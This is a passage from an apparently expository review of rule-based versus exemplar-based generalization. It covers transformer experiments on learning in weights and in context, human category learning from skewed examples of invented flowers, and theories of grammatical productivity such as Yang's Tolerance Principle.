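On the photographs, networks trained on the bottom row's proportions did about as well on the test combination as zero-shot networks, so the correlation alone does not determine how a network will classify the test items. But the bottom row includes the test combination, so those networks did not have to extrapolate to it. The comparison is better evidence that coverage matters than that the networks had switched from exemplars to a rule.

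### Weights and context in transformers

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the partial-exposure test to transformers in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. Each input was a sequence of 12 labelled items followed by a query. Each item was a list of numbers in which one half represented colour and the other shape, so neither feature was easier to learn.

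To test learning in the weights, the researchers kept the labels fixed throughout training and filled the context with items that didn't help answer the query. In all ten training runs, the networks classified the missing combination by the predictive feature, as a rule learner would.

To test learning in context, the researchers first trained networks on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, so that the networks had to look up the answer in the context. The networks could solve these sequences either by applying a rule or by comparing the query with the examples. The researchers then put the partial-exposure items in the context. The networks now chose the two candidate labels about equally often, as an exemplar learner would. They were not guessing at random, because they avoided a third label in each context that was unrelated to the query. The item corresponding to the green diamond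 appeared twice as often as the others, but removing the repetition did not change the pattern of results, so token counts do not explain the rule-like answers from the weights.

In the task with the ring of images, transformers applied a rule to the context and stored examples in their weights. Here they instead stored a rule in their weights and relied on examples in the context.

Chan and colleagues also tested a language model with 70 billion parameters. In one prompt, a red triangle and a red square were labelled "hib" and a blue square "fep". These examples appeared six times in shuffled order, and the model then had to label a blue triangle. Because the model might already be biased towards colour or shape, the baseline was a prompt without the red square, where the blue triangle matched one example in colour and the other in shape. The model leaned towards colour in the baseline.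 With the red square included, only colour fully predicted the label, and the model used colour more often than in the baseline. It likewise used shape more often in another version, where shape was the predictive feature. The effect was smaller in a model with 7 billion parameters and almost absent in one with 1 billion.

Changing the training data made the small transformers more rule-based in context, but adding layers did not. After the researchers trained one on partial-exposure sequences in which the predictive feature always determined the correct answer, it applied the rule to new sequences. They suggested that ordinary language contains enough rule-like structure to have a similar effect on large models. The experiment shows that training data can change how a transformer uses its context, but not that language caused the difference between the small and large language models.

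Current models are far more capable than the 70-billion-parameter model of 2022, and later studies have used other tasks to compare learning through weights with learning from context. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its context or through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights. Some of the facts named a fictional celebrity and then described them, for example as the director of a particular film. When the researchers gave the description and asked for the name, the fine-tuned model was almost always wrong, while the model given the facts in context was nearly always right. Fine-tuning did better when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. It also improved when the researchers had a model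 draw inferences in context and added them to the training data.

These results seem to favour learning from context, whereas the small transformers had followed rules only from their weights. But a model could be good at reversing facts and bad at ignoring irrelevant features, or vice versa. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026), 18 models learned artificial grammars and had to assign higher probabilities to grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning worked better than in-context learning on new strings from the training language. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the training language.

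In *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, Ootani (2026) tested networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters on scenes containing two objects. The networks learned to answer questions about the left object's shape and the right object's colour, but were never trained on questions about the right object's shape. Accuracy on those questions ended at or below chance, even though the input always contained the answer. Ootani regards this as consistent with the 2022 finding that small transformers use their context in an exemplar-like way.

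### One scale or two processes

Rules and exemplars may not be separate kinds of learning, as a rule may be similarity judged on very few features. In the GCM example above, the score was 0.275 with equal attention to colour and shape. It falls to 0.125 when colour gets 60% of the attention, 0.015 when it gets 80%, and zero when it gets all of it.

Pothos had argued that rules and similarity lie on a continuum. Dominey (2005) replied in *The discontinuity between rules and similarity* that Pothos should demonstrate a single mechanism that covers the whole continuum. The generalized context model (GCM) is such a mechanism for coloured shapes, but column subtraction would be much harder to cover this way. The rule for subtraction is a series of steps that uses every digit, so someone who ignores some of the digits in 913 − 457 cannot get the answer by comparing the rest with stored problems.

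Marcus (2005), in *Opposites detract*, objected to treating rules and similarity as opposites, since people may use either or both in the same domain. The experiments in which people already knew a rule but were still influenced by similar examples support this. A middling score could therefore come from a learner that uses both, or from one that uses only similarity but gives some features more weight than others.

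In *Rules work on one representation; similarity compares two representations*, Bailey (2005) argues that a rule applies abstract knowledge mainly to the item itself, while similarity relates the item to another of the same type. By this criterion, the GCM uses similarity even when all its attention is on colour and its score is zero. The partial-exposure test measures which features affect the answer, and Bailey's distinction is about the process that produces it.

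### Looking inside the network

Some researchers have looked for evidence of the process in the order in which a network learns things. Jasper Jian and Christopher Manning reported that a language model learned to distinguish classes of verbs before it learned the differences between verbs in the same class, and took this as evidence that abstraction comes first. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, reproduced this order with simulated learners that had no means of abstraction. Each learner kept a separate count of the words that followed each verb and estimated the probability of a word as

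(count + k) / (n + kV)

where n is the number of observations of the verb, V is the size of the vocabulary and k controls how cautious the learner is. With 1,000 words and a single observation, a learner with k = 0.001 gives the observed word a probability of 0.5, while one with k = 1 gives it only 0.002.

When k was 0.1 or less, differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98% of runs. When k was 1, differences between classes appeared first in 70%. The order reversed because the two kinds of difference were detected by different criteria. Individual differences counted only once the average distance between verbs in a class passed a fixed threshold, which takes a cautious learner a long time. Class differences counted as soon as verbs were further from the other class than from their own, however small the distances. Houghton and Kapatsinski also question whether knowledge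 of classes can be separated from knowledge of individual verbs in a neural network, where the same weights may carry both.

A more detailed behavioural test compares a network's predictions with those of explicit strategies. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), transformers predicted the next item in sequences generated by random processes. A memorizing strategy infers which of the training processes probably produced the sequence and predicts from that. A generalizing strategy uses only frequencies in the sequence itself, such as how often one item follows another. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) used a similar method on several tasks and found that transformers mainly moved between a memorizing and a generalizing strategy.

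Even when a network's responses match a strategy perfectly, they don't show how the network carries it out. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two networks that respond identically to every input at a chosen moment but have different internal connections. Testing those responses could never distinguish the networks, but recordings from one internal unit did so with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

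He and colleagues also trained 30 networks to output whether the number of ones so far in a sequence was odd or even, and all 30 were perfectly accurate. To find the units that carried the answer, they replaced the activity of a few units with activity from a different sequence and checked whether the network's output changed to the answer for that sequence. By this test, two units were enough in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

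Intervening in this way is more informative than only reading a network's activity. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that simple two-layer networks can compute the same function with almost any pattern of similarities between items in the hidden layer. They demonstrated this by arranging the items' hidden-layer representations in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's answers. If the network also has to withstand random changes to its weights, this freedom largely disappears and the hidden layer must reflect the structure of the task.

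*Representation biases* (2025) uses a stricter standard, counting information as represented only if researchers can read it reliably from the network's activity and that activity affects what the network does. A network that had learned to sort daxes from feps might well contain readable information about both colour and shape. To test whether it follows the colour rule, researchers could change the activity that carries shape and see if the network's answers stay the same.

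## Skewed examples in human category learning

In most category-learning experiments, every item appears equally often, but infants at home see some objects far more often than others. Clerkin, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *Real-world visual statistics and infants' first-learned object names*, fitted eight infants with head cameras and paid people to label the objects in 5,775 images from 147 mealtimes, which yielded 745 types of object. Seven types, all with names that children learn early, made up a third of the reported sightings, while over three-quarters of the types appeared in 25 images or fewer. The paper's exponent of 2.44 describes how the number of object types falls as frequency rises. It corresponds to a Zipf exponent α of 1/(2.44 − 1), or about 0.7. The fit covers only the most common objects.

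*Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view* (Yang, Sepuri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar skew in 868 hours of home video from 31 children aged 5 to 36 months. A few categories, such as cups and chairs, dominated what the children saw. Software identified the objects. An earlier analysis, *Quantifying infants' everyday experiences with objects in a large corpus* (Yang, Sepuri and colleagues, 2025), checked 100 frames and found that about 71% of the software's detections were correct and that it had caught 81% of the objects present. Errors of that size could distort the counts for rare categories, but they probably did not produce the overall skew, which people labelling images by hand had also found.

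Within a category, too, some objects appear much more often than others. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, tracked individual cups, spoons, chairs and other objects in recordings of 87 mealtimes from 14 infants. On average, the object an infant saw most often accounted for 48% of its category's appearances, and the top three accounted for 78%. Yet infants of about this age recognize unfamiliar cups or shoes as readily as their own.

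### Three experiments with invented flowers

Carvalho and colleagues tested how showing some examples more often than others affects the breadth of a category. They used 21 invented flowers that changed gradually along a continuum, with the centre, for example, going from a diamond to a circle. In the first experiment, 80 students learned to tell flowers 1 to 5 from flowers 17 to 21, with feedback after each answer. They then classified all 21 flowers without feedback, including the 11 in the middle that they had never seen.

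Students saw flowers from each category 60 times. In the first category, one flower appeared 40 times and the others 5 times each. In the other category, all flowers appeared equally often. The frequent flower was either at the outer edge of the continuum (flower 1), in the centre of its category (flower 3) or at the edge nearest the other category (flower 5). Every student learned all three versions, each with a different set of flowers.

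The researchers set each student's boundary at the midpoint between the highest-numbered flower the student put in the first category and the lowest-numbered one the student put in the second. If these were flowers 14 and 10, the boundary was 12. A higher boundary means a broader first category. The average boundary was 11.26 when the frequent flower was at the outer edge, 10.58 when it was in the centre and 11.96 when it was nearest the other category.

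These differences are small. The paper reports an effect size of 0.001, which would mean that the position of the frequent flower explained 0.1% of the variation in boundaries. This is probably a misprint, because the published averages and confidence intervals imply about 0.05, the figure the researchers used to plan their next experiments.

Carvalho and colleagues call the version with the frequent flower in the centre "normal" and the other two "skewed", and conclude that skewed input leads to broader categories. But all three versions have the same frequencies, 40, 5, 5, 5 and 5, so they are equally skewed in the sense used here. The first experiment shows that it matters which flower is frequent. Testing whether unevenness itself matters requires a version of the first category in which all the flowers are equally frequent, and only the second and third experiments had one.

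The second experiment had 108 participants, recruited online, who each learned one version. Each category now appeared 40 times. In the skewed versions, the frequent flower appeared either 28 times, with the others appearing 3 times each, or 32 times, with the others appearing twice each. Which of these two splits participants saw had no significant effect. In the uniform version, every flower appeared 8 times. The average boundary was 10.03 with the frequent flower at the outer edge, 9.51 with it in the centre, 11.25 with it nearest the other category, and 11.12 with uniform frequencies.

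The third experiment had no second category. Its 121 participants saw flowers 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 with the label "A", then judged whether each of the 21 flowers was an A. The category's breadth, measured as the distance between its two boundaries, averaged 10.00 when the central flower was the frequent one, 10.44 when flower 7 was, 12.53 when flower 15 was, and 13.44 when all five were equally frequent. Without a second category, the versions with flower 7 or flower 15 as the frequent one are mirror images. The difference of about two flowers between them must therefore come from chance or from the way people perceive the continuum, and it is far larger than the difference between 10.00 and 10.44.

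In both experiments, uniform training produced categories about as broad as the broadest ones from uneven training. This is evidence against the idea that skew itself broadens a category, but it is weakened because the researchers did not assign people to the uniform training at random. They added the uniform groups, of 26 and 29 people, at a reviewer's suggestion after testing the others.

### Stored flowers or an estimated spread

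In the Generalized Context Model, the exemplar model described earlier, a frequent item extends its category further the closer it is to the boundary. The model therefore predicts that, in the first two experiments, the boundary will be lowest when the frequent flower is at the outer edge, higher when it is in the centre and highest when it is nearest the other category. This order holds for any sensitivity above zero. Giving each repetition less weight than the one before would bring the three boundaries closer together but could not reverse their order.

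People's boundaries were instead lowest when the frequent flower was in the centre. The table compares these boundaries with the predictions of two models, calculated from the frequencies in the first experiment. The exemplar model has a sensitivity of 0.5 per step.

| Frequent flower | People, first experiment | People, second experiment | Exemplar model | Mean-and-spread model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
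| Outer edge | 11.26 | 10.03 | 10.47 | 10.20 |
| Centre | 10.58 | 9.51 | 10.87 | 9.31 |
| Nearest the other category | 11.96 | 11.25 | 11.51 | 11.40 |
| None (uniform) | not tested | 11.12 | 11.00 | 11.00 |

The mean-and-spread model stores no flowers. It estimates each category's average position and standard deviation, which measures how widely the examples spread around that average. It then treats each category as a bell curve and assigns a new flower to the category whose curve makes it more likely. The standard deviation is 0.91 steps when the central flower is the frequent one, 1.34 when the frequent flower is at either edge, and 1.41 when all are equally frequent. Frequent flowers at the outer edge pull the average away from the other category, but they also make the category look more variable, and the second effect is larger. The model's boundaries therefore fall in the same order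 as the human ones.

Carvalho and colleagues propose that learners combine the frequencies they see with a bias towards expecting the most common examples to fall in the middle of a category. They also suggest that extreme examples may make a category seem more variable.

The evidence against the exemplar model is weak, however, because it depends on the difference between the outer edge and the centre. In the first experiment, this difference was only marginally significant (p = .062). In the second, the paper reports p = .031, but the averages differ by about half a flower and their 95% confidence intervals (9.28 to 10.79 and 8.70 to 10.34) overlap heavily.

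The third experiment cannot distinguish the exemplar model from the mean-and-spread model, because both predict the same order of category breadths. Suppose the exemplar model accepts any flower whose total similarity to the stored ones exceeds a threshold, set to give the observed breadth of 13.44 after uniform training. With the same sensitivity as before, the model predicts a breadth of 11.21 when the central flower is frequent and 12.93 when a flower at either end is frequent. A frequent flower at one end extends the category on that side by more than it shrinks it on the other.

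### Expecting a single peak

Older experiments give better evidence that people start by assuming a central peak. In *Distributional Expectations and the Induction of Category Structure* (1986), Flannagan, Fried and Holyoak showed 48 students abstract patterns made of three coloured rectangles, each of which came in ten sizes, and told them that one artist had painted them all. For half the students, medium-small or medium-large sizes were the most common, and frequency fell away on both sides. For the other half, the distribution was U-shaped, so the smallest and largest sizes were common and the middle ones almost never occurred. The students then judged whether each of 125 test patterns was by the same artist.

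After 20 examples, students in the first group had learned roughly where their peak was. Those in the U-shaped group accepted middle-sized patterns more often than extreme ones, although almost all the examples they had seen were extreme. A learner that remembered only the average size and the spread would make this mistake. After 150 examples, the students accepted middle and extreme sizes about equally often. In a second experiment, eight students saw 600 examples over four days, and by the end their answers followed the U shape.

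Flannagan and colleagues then had people learn two categories, one after the other, with patterns that looked quite different. People who had first learned a category with a central peak made the usual mistake on a U-shaped one. Those who had first learned another U-shaped category did not, and neither did those who had first learned a skewed category, in which the most common size was near the middle and no larger size occurred. These two groups avoided the mistake even though they were tested after only 25 examples of the new category.

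The paper explains these results with two processes. People first try to fit the examples to a shape they expect, which requires only a few summary numbers. When too many examples don't fit, they switch to a more flexible strategy, such as storing individual examples. On this account, skewed training can make people rely more on stored examples because it violates their expectations about the category. But the transfer experiments had only four people in each condition. The researchers also point out that the skewed and U-shaped distributions both had many examples at an end of their range, so people may have learned to expect this pattern rather than to store examples.

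### More examples and more varied ones

Skew also changes how much variety a learner gets from a fixed number of presentations. In the first flower experiment, the frequencies 40, 5, 5, 5 and 5 have an entropy of 1.58 bits. Three equally frequent flowers would have the same entropy, and five would have 2.32 bits. Classic research on the number and variety of examples is therefore relevant to skew, although it did not vary skew directly.

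In much of this research, the experimenter makes up a pattern, such as an arrangement of dots, and alters this prototype slightly or severely to produce the members of a category. In 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele reported that people could classify the prototype, which they had never seen, more easily than other new members of its category. People who had learned more varied patterns were also better at classifying new ones that differed greatly from the prototype.

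The benefit of variety depends on the number of examples. In *Category breadth and the abstraction of prototypical information*, Homa and Vosburgh (1976) compared categories of only slight distortions of a prototype with categories that mixed slight and severe ones. Mixed training led to better performance on new patterns when the category had many examples, but training on slight distortions alone worked better when it had only three. A few widely scattered examples presumably reveal little about what they have in common.

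*Prototype abstraction and the rejection of extraneous patterns* reports that the number of training examples in a category strongly affected generalization, both immediately and a week later. A larger category could have seemed to generalize better simply because people chose it whenever they were unsure. To prevent this, the experiment let people put test patterns in a "junk" category, and nearly half of the patterns belonged to neither of the two categories they had learned.

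These results, like those with the imaginary club members, can be explained without a prototype in memory, because a learner that stores more examples is more likely to have one that resembles a new pattern. In *Evaluation of exemplar-based generalization and the abstraction of categorical information*, Busemeyer, Dewey and Medin (1984) examined whether stored examples alone could explain such findings or whether people must also form prototypes.

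Repeating one object can also add variety, if the learner sees it from different angles. Ramirez and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on six categories, such as cars and chairs, using about 600 pictures of six objects for each category. In the uniform sets, each object appeared in about the same number of pictures, while in the infant-like sets, one object in each category appeared in about 35% of that category's pictures. The networks trained on infant-like sets classified pictures of new objects more accurately, and this held for three ways of choosing the views.

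The frequent flower looked the same all 40 times, whereas the frequent car appeared in about 200 different views. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that learning how one car's appearance can change helps a learner recognize other cars under the same changes. The experiment shows that presenting some objects more often than others need not reduce variety among the images, although the networks are not models of infant learning.

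### Rare items in a skewed stream

Skew can help people learn rare items. In experiments on visual statistical learning, people watch a continuous stream of images in which certain groups of three always appear together, and are later tested on recognizing these triplets. In *Visual statistical learning is facilitated in Zipfian distributions*, Lavi-Rotbain and Arnon (2020) compared streams with equally frequent triplets to streams where triplet frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution. Both children and adults learned more from the Zipfian streams. They did better even on the low-frequency triplets, which more repetition cannot explain.

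Frequent triplets may help people discover the rare ones, because someone who recognizes a common triplet knows where it ends and the next one begins. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* describes a similar effect in infants, who use their own names to pick out neighbouring words. The same article suggests that contrast may also help, since rare items stand out against common ones.

Otsuka, Miura and Saiki (2023), in *Consciousness influences the enhancement of visual statistical learning in Zipfian distributions*, found evidence that awareness contributes to the benefit of skew. They asked people to bet on their answers and to report which regularities they had noticed. Zipfian streams again improved learning, and also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy, particularly for frequent triplets. A statistical analysis linked the benefit of skew to awareness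 of the regularities during training. The study did not manipulate awareness directly, so the awareness could partly be a result of better learning.

These experiments show that skew can improve learning across the whole training set, including the rare triplets. But recognizing a triplet requires memory for a particular combination of images, so the experiments do not test whether people apply what they learned to new combinations. Artificial-language studies, in which people have to use a grammatical pattern with new words, come closer to testing that.

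### Broad categories without rules

Learners can form a broad category without using a rule. Someone who classifies the flowers by the rule "below 12 is A" and someone who compares them with remembered ones can draw the same boundary. The exemplar model of the third flower experiment has no rule, yet lowering its sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.4 widens the category from 13.4 to 15.4 flowers after uniform training.

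Broader generalization is not always better. The flowers between the two trained categories had no correct label, so a boundary at 12 was no more accurate than one at 10. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that broad categories may help young children by reducing the number of categories they need to learn, but may also explain why children apply words to things the words do not cover.

The flowers in each set also differed in only one feature, which determined the category. Unlike the partial-exposure test, the experiments had no irrelevant feature that a rule user would ignore, so they cannot show whether people used rules or similarity.

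## Which grammatical rules people extend to new words

English speakers form the past tense of a new verb by adding "-ed". They do not model it on "catch, caught" or "teach, taught", although children hear both verbs often. Linguists call a rule productive if speakers apply it to words they have never heard it with. Frequency seems to affect which rules become productive, but researchers disagree about which frequencies matter. Some count the different words a rule applies to or the words that break it, while others look for one very common word or many rare ones.

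### Many different words

Joan Bybee and many other linguists have observed that people tend to extend a rule to new words more readily when it applies to more distinct words. On this view, hearing "walked" a thousand times strengthens the memory of "walked" but teaches a learner little about other verbs.

*Variability and Detection of Invariant Structure* (Gómez, 2002) tested the idea on adults and 18-month-old infants. They heard three-word strings such as "pel kicey jic", in which the first word determined the last and the middle word came from a pool of varying size. Adults learned which first and last words went together when the pool had 24 words, but not when it had 12 or fewer. Gómez proposed that the constant parts of a string stand out more when the rest keeps changing.

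Onnis, Monaghan and colleagues (2004), in *Variability is the spice of learning*, used the same recordings to test whether people would accept new words in the middle. All 36 students heard 432 strings built from three pairs of first and last words. Those trained with 24 middle words heard 72 different strings six times each, and those trained with two heard six strings 72 times each. Half of the test strings contained a new middle word, and the students had to reject those with mismatched first and last words. They did better after training with 24 middle words than with two, but so did students trained with only one. A simple count of types cannot explain why one middle word worked better than two. Onnis and colleagues suggest that when the middle never changes, the differences between the pairs stand out instead.

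Wonnacott, Boyd and colleagues (2012), in *Input effects on the acquisition of a novel phrasal construction*, taught five-year-olds an invented sentence pattern with either one verb or four. The children who heard four verbs extended the pattern to new verbs more readily.

*Interactions Between Linear Order and Lexical Distributions in Artificial Language Learning* (Jenkins, Ramscar and Wonnacott, 2025) compared the effects of types (how many different objects an affix goes with) and tokens (how often those objects appear). In the study, 260 adults learned two affixes, each of which went with six objects of one kind and two of another. When all objects appeared equally often, people chose the right affix for new objects more often when the objects belonged to the larger group. This advantage shrank when the objects in the smaller group appeared most often, but it did not reverse, although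 a computer model of learning had predicted that it would for prefixes.

### One very common verb

In everyday English, a single verb often dominates a sentence pattern. "Give" is by far the most common verb in sentences like "she gave him a book", and its meaning is close to that of the whole pattern. *Learning argument structure generalizations* (Goldberg, Casenhiser and Sethuraman, 2004) reported that adults learned a new pattern better when one verb dominated the examples. A familiar verb like this could help learners extend the pattern to other verbs by analogy.

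Casenhiser and Goldberg (2005), in *Fast mapping between a phrasal form and meaning*, found the same advantage of skewed training in six-year-olds. The children watched 16 short animations, about three minutes in all, with sentences such as "the rabbit the hat moopos" for a rabbit appearing on a hat. In the skewed version, one invented verb occurred in eight of the sentences. The balanced version used the same number of verbs but spread the sentences more evenly over them. When the children then heard new sentences and picked the matching scene, those with skewed training did better.

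The test was lenient. Wonnacott and colleagues point out that a child could pass by learning that this word order has something to do with appearing, without knowing which noun names the thing that appears. The order of the examples may matter as much as their frequencies. In *Optimizing the input for learning of L2-specific constructions*, Pulido (2024) reports that adults in a 2007 study by Goldberg and colleagues learned better from skewed examples when those with the frequent verb all came first than from skewed examples in random order or from balanced ones.

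Attempts to reproduce the advantage with second-language learners have mostly failed. Nakamura (2012), in *Input skewedness, consistency, and order of frequent verbs*, found no benefit of skew for adults' comprehension. Year and Gordon found no significant difference among Korean children learning English, and two studies of Thai speakers favoured balanced examples. In the latest replication, *Balanced vs. Skewed Input in L2 Argument Construction Learning*, Kaleta (2026) split 80 Polish students of English into four equal groups, two with skewed training, one with balanced training and one with none. The results again favoured balanced training, although that group clearly outperformed the untrained students only on scenes common in everyday life.

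These studies do not rule out a benefit for children learning their first language. They may also have mixed learners who use different strategies. In one of the Thai studies, only balanced examples helped people who knew the rule in advance, but skewed examples worked better for people who did not. Pulido taught English speakers to choose between Spanish verbs meaning "become". Among those given an explicit rule, people with low working memory learned more from skewed examples, and those with high working memory learned more from balanced ones. Varied examples give a learner more chances to test a rule, but they put more strain on memory.

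Skewed word frequencies do not necessarily hinder people from extending grammatical knowledge either. In *The Effect of Zipfian Frequency Variations on Category Formation* (Schuler, Reeder and colleagues, 2017), three words of the same grammatical category occurred 18, 66 and 132 times, and adults still learned the category from the words' shared contexts.

### Few enough exceptions

The linguist Charles Yang proposes an exact limit on how many exceptions a productive rule can have. According to his Tolerance Principle, which Yang (2018), in *Three Equations*, summarizes, a rule that could apply to N types in a learner's vocabulary is productive only if the number of exceptions, e, satisfies

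e ≤ N / ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 types the limit is 21.7, so the rule can have 21 exceptions. The tolerated share falls as the vocabulary grows, from 4 exceptions among 10 types to 144 among 1,000.

The formula is derived from the time it takes to find a word's form. Suppose a speaker with a rule checks a list of e exceptions before applying it, so a regular word takes e checks. A speaker without the rule searches a list of all N words, starting with the most common. Under the Zipf formula with α = 1, the word of rank k has probability 1/(kH), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, and takes k checks to find. Each word therefore adds 1/H to the average number of checks, for a total of N/H, or roughly N/ln N. If there are many more exceptions than that, the rule slows the speaker down. The resulting test counts only types, although its derivation uses token frequencies.

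Common verbs are often irregular, so the principle predicts that children take a while to learn "-ed". In five million words of speech to children, 76 of the 200 most frequent past-tense verbs were irregular, about twice the limit of 37. A child who knew those 200 verbs and then learned only regular ones would need to know 468 verbs in total before "-ed" became productive. Recordings of a boy called Adam offer a rough check. He used irregular past tenses correctly until he was nearly three, when he said "What dat feeled like?". By then he had used 300 verbs in the recordings, 57 of them irregular, slightly over the limit of 52. Yang attributes the excess to regular verbs that Adam knew but the recordings missed.

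The principle may also explain why children extend some patterns too far and later stop. Another explanation is entrenchment, in which hearing a word often in one pattern discourages people from using it in another. In a 2008 experiment that inspired Perek and Goldberg (2015), adults were reluctant to use verbs in new patterns if most verbs in the language had occurred in only one. They were also less willing to use a verb in one pattern if they had often heard it in the other. But Yang points out that children produce sentences such as "I said her no", although "say" is among the most frequent English verbs and adults always use it with "to" ("I said no to her").

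His own explanation relies on counting exceptions. In the speech to children, 49 verbs described someone coming to have something, in a sense broad enough to include "say". Of these, 38 occurred in the "give her a book" pattern and 11 did not. The limit for 49 verbs is 12 exceptions, so a child should extend the pattern to the other 11, including "say". In a larger vocabulary with 92 such verbs, 42 do not occur in the pattern and the limit is 20, so the child should stop extending it to the whole class.

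People can also extend a rule to new words when most words they have learned do not follow it. In *Effects of Frequency and Distribution on Learning Minority Defaults*, Pertsova, Prickett and Chen taught people three plural suffixes. Two depended on the noun's final sounds, and the third went with the remaining 8 of the 40 nouns. Participants who could state at least one rule afterwards usually gave the third suffix to new words that fitted neither sound pattern. The others tended to give such words the most frequent suffix. Yang's principle allows a rule covering 40 nouns to have at most 10 exceptions, and the third suffix has 32. The principle can allow a rule for this suffix only if learners first form the two narrower rules, which leaves eight nouns and no exceptions. Its prediction therefore depends on how learners divide up the vocabulary before they count exceptions.

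### Words that occur once

Harald Baayen's measure of productivity takes account of tokens. For all the words in a sample that follow a given rule,

P = number of types that occur exactly once / number of tokens

If an ending occurs 1,000 times in a text and 50 of the words with that ending occur only once, P is 0.05. P estimates the chance that the next word with the ending will be new to the text. An ending found only on a few common words will have a P close to zero, however many tokens it has. P falls as a sample grows, so comparisons between rules require samples with the same number of tokens.

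### Two suffixes and their stems

Pankratz and colleagues build on Baayen's idea but count all low-frequency types, including those that occur more than once. They propose that people prefer to extend the rule they have encountered with more of these types. This would explain why skewed frequencies and a higher type count both help, since either one produces more low-frequency types when the number of tokens is fixed.

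Their experiment had 102 participants, two of whom they excluded for taking notes. The other 100 learned plural nouns such as "hargmo" and "puthni" from pictures of pairs of objects. Each noun took either "-mo" or "-ni", and each suffix had its own stems. Training had three blocks, each with 24 tokens per suffix.

In one group, one suffix had stems that occurred 14, 6, 3 and 1 times per block, while the other had four equally frequent stems. In the other group, one suffix had four equally frequent stems and the other had eight. Participants then chose a suffix for eight familiar stems and eight new ones.

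The preregistered analysis did not show a preference for either suffix. The estimated probability that a person would give a new word the suffix with the rarer stems was 53%, with a 95% interval from 47% to 59%. Many people used each suffix about half the time, which was also how often each had occurred in training.

The researchers had also planned to analyze separately the people who got at least 75% of the familiar stems right, but 95 of the 100 did, so excluding the other five barely changed the result. The 77 people who made no mistakes on familiar stems chose the suffix with the rarer stems 56% of the time, or for about 4.5 of the eight new words, with an interval from 50% to 63%. Pankratz and colleagues label this analysis exploratory. An earlier report of the experiment, Pankratz, Kirby and Culbertson (2024), *Why are languages skewed?*, gave only the result for the perfect learners.

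The 56% combines the two groups, so it does not establish separate effects of skew and type count. The estimated difference between the groups was close to zero, but its interval extends about 13 percentage points in either direction, so it is too early to say that skew and type count help equally.

Unexpectedly, people tended to be more accurate on stems they had seen less often, mainly in the skewed set, although the estimate was also consistent with no effect. Pankratz and colleagues suggest that some participants memorized the stems that took one suffix and used the other suffix for everything else. The four equally frequent stems would be the easiest to memorize, so the other suffix would become the default for rare and new stems.

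This strategy would combine stored examples with a rule, much like RULEX. But someone who followed it consistently would give the default suffix to all eight new words. If the other perfect learners chose at random, only about one in eight would have to use the strategy to produce an average of 56%.

### Six strategies compared

Pankratz and colleagues next simulated learners with different strategies. Each simulated learner has an urn for each suffix, containing the 72 tokens it saw in training. To choose a suffix for the first new word, it adds k imaginary tokens to the urn it prefers and then picks an urn in proportion to the totals:

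P(preferred suffix) = (72 + k) / (144 + k)

The value of k varies randomly around an average set by the researchers. With k = 50, the learner chooses its preferred suffix 63% of the time. The perfect learners' 56% corresponds to a k of about 21.

The strategies differ in which urn, if either, the learner prefers:

| Strategy | Four skewed stems or four equal stems | Four equal stems or eight equal stems |
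|---|---|---|
| Match the training frequencies | no preference | no preference |
| Most types | no preference | eight |
| Tolerance Principle | no preference | eight |
| Most frequent single type | skewed | four |
| Lowest entropy | skewed | four |
| Most low-frequency types | skewed | eight |

Under the Tolerance Principle, a learner who knows eight stems can accept at most three exceptions to a rule, but each suffix has four exceptions. With 12 stems the limit rises to four, so only the suffix with eight stems qualifies. The strategies did not include Baayen's measure, P, because it was zero for both suffixes after three blocks, when even the rarest stem had occurred three times.

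The perfect learners' choices suggest that one group prefers the skewed stems and the other prefers the eight stems. Only the last strategy in the table produces this pattern, but matching the training frequencies fits the full sample of 100 people.

The comparison also leaves out mixtures of strategies. Suppose two-thirds of learners prefer the suffix with the most types and one-third prefer the one with the most frequent single type. In the group with skewed stems, learners who count types have no overall preference, so the net preference for the suffix with skewed stems is one-third. In the other group, two-thirds favour the suffix with eight stems and one-third favour the one with four, so the net preference for the suffix with eight stems is also one-third. This mixture gives the same average result as a weaker preference for low-frequency types.

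The evidence for the proposal is weak. Besides their own data, Pankratz and colleagues cite seven comparisons from earlier studies in which the distribution with more low-frequency types led to better generalization. Five varied the number of types, so type count alone could explain them. The other two, by Goldberg and her colleagues, compared skewed and balanced examples, and their results have been hard to reproduce with second-language learners. The proposal usefully covers both kinds of result with one principle, but a larger preregistered experiment would have to show that people have the preference.

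### Estimating what is still to come

A preference for rules that apply to rare words could be rational. A new word is unlikely to take a suffix if all the words that take it have probably come up already, so a suffix that probably has more words to come is a better choice.

Suppose each suffix has one more stem that the learner has not heard, as common as the rarest one heard so far. For the suffix with four equally frequent stems, the missing stem would be one of five, and the chance of not hearing it in 24 random draws is (4/5)^24, or 0.5%. For the suffix with eight stems, the chance is (8/9)^24, or 6%. For the skewed suffix, whose rarest stem occurred once in 24 tokens, the missing stem would have a probability of about 1/25, and the chance is (24/25)^24, or 38%. A learner who has heard only four equally frequent stems therefore has good reason to think there are no others.

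Pankratz and colleagues built a more realistic version of this calculation, in which the learner uses the sample to estimate the probability of the unheard stems. This estimate shrinks as the sample grows. In this model, a learner who suspects that one stem is missing slightly prefers the suffix with rarer stems after 24 tokens, but the preference almost disappears by 72 tokens. It also disappears if the learner suspects that many stems are missing.

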